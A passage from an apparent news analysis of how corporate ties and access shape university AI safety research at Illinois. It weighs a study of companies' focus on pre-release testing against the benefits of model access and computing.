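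Strauss and colleagues found that the companies increasingly concentrated on pre-release work, such as alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend) and testing, and paid less attention to bias and other problems that appear once people use a model. They also found little research on important subjects including healthcare, finance, misinformation and features that make a product persuasive or addictive.

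The Illinois sample looks rather similar, with plenty of testing and little on what happens to users. Strauss and colleagues describe what companies and universities published but don't test whether one caused the other's choices, so their study doesn't show that Illinois researchers copied their company partners. Pre-release testing is also the easiest part of the problem for outsiders to work on, because only the companies hold detailed records of how millions of people use their models. Limited access to those records could therefore explain the gap at a university, even without the commercial interest that produces it at a company.

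Researchers who defend company ties can reasonably reply that much of this work would be impossible without those ties. Kang's group could show that fine-tuning removes GPT-4's safeguards only because OpenAI let it fine-tune the model. Only Microsoft could check whether DecodingTrust's findings affected its services. University groups also struggle to pay for computing. Kang received computing from the Center for AI Safety as part of his Schmidt Sciences support.

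Companies can also point researchers to problems that matter outside the laboratory. Capital One wants to know why AI agents fail during long tasks because those failures could affect its customers. The bank's interest doesn't make the research less sound, and an academic working alone might choose a neater but less useful problem.

These benefits don't remove the concern about influence, because the help that makes a study possible can also affect its subject. A company can grant permission only for studies of questions it wants answered. Using open models partly avoids this problem. The tamper-resistance team needed no developer's approval, and anyone who doubted its results could download the same models and repeat the work. But its findings may not apply to the closed models that most people use.
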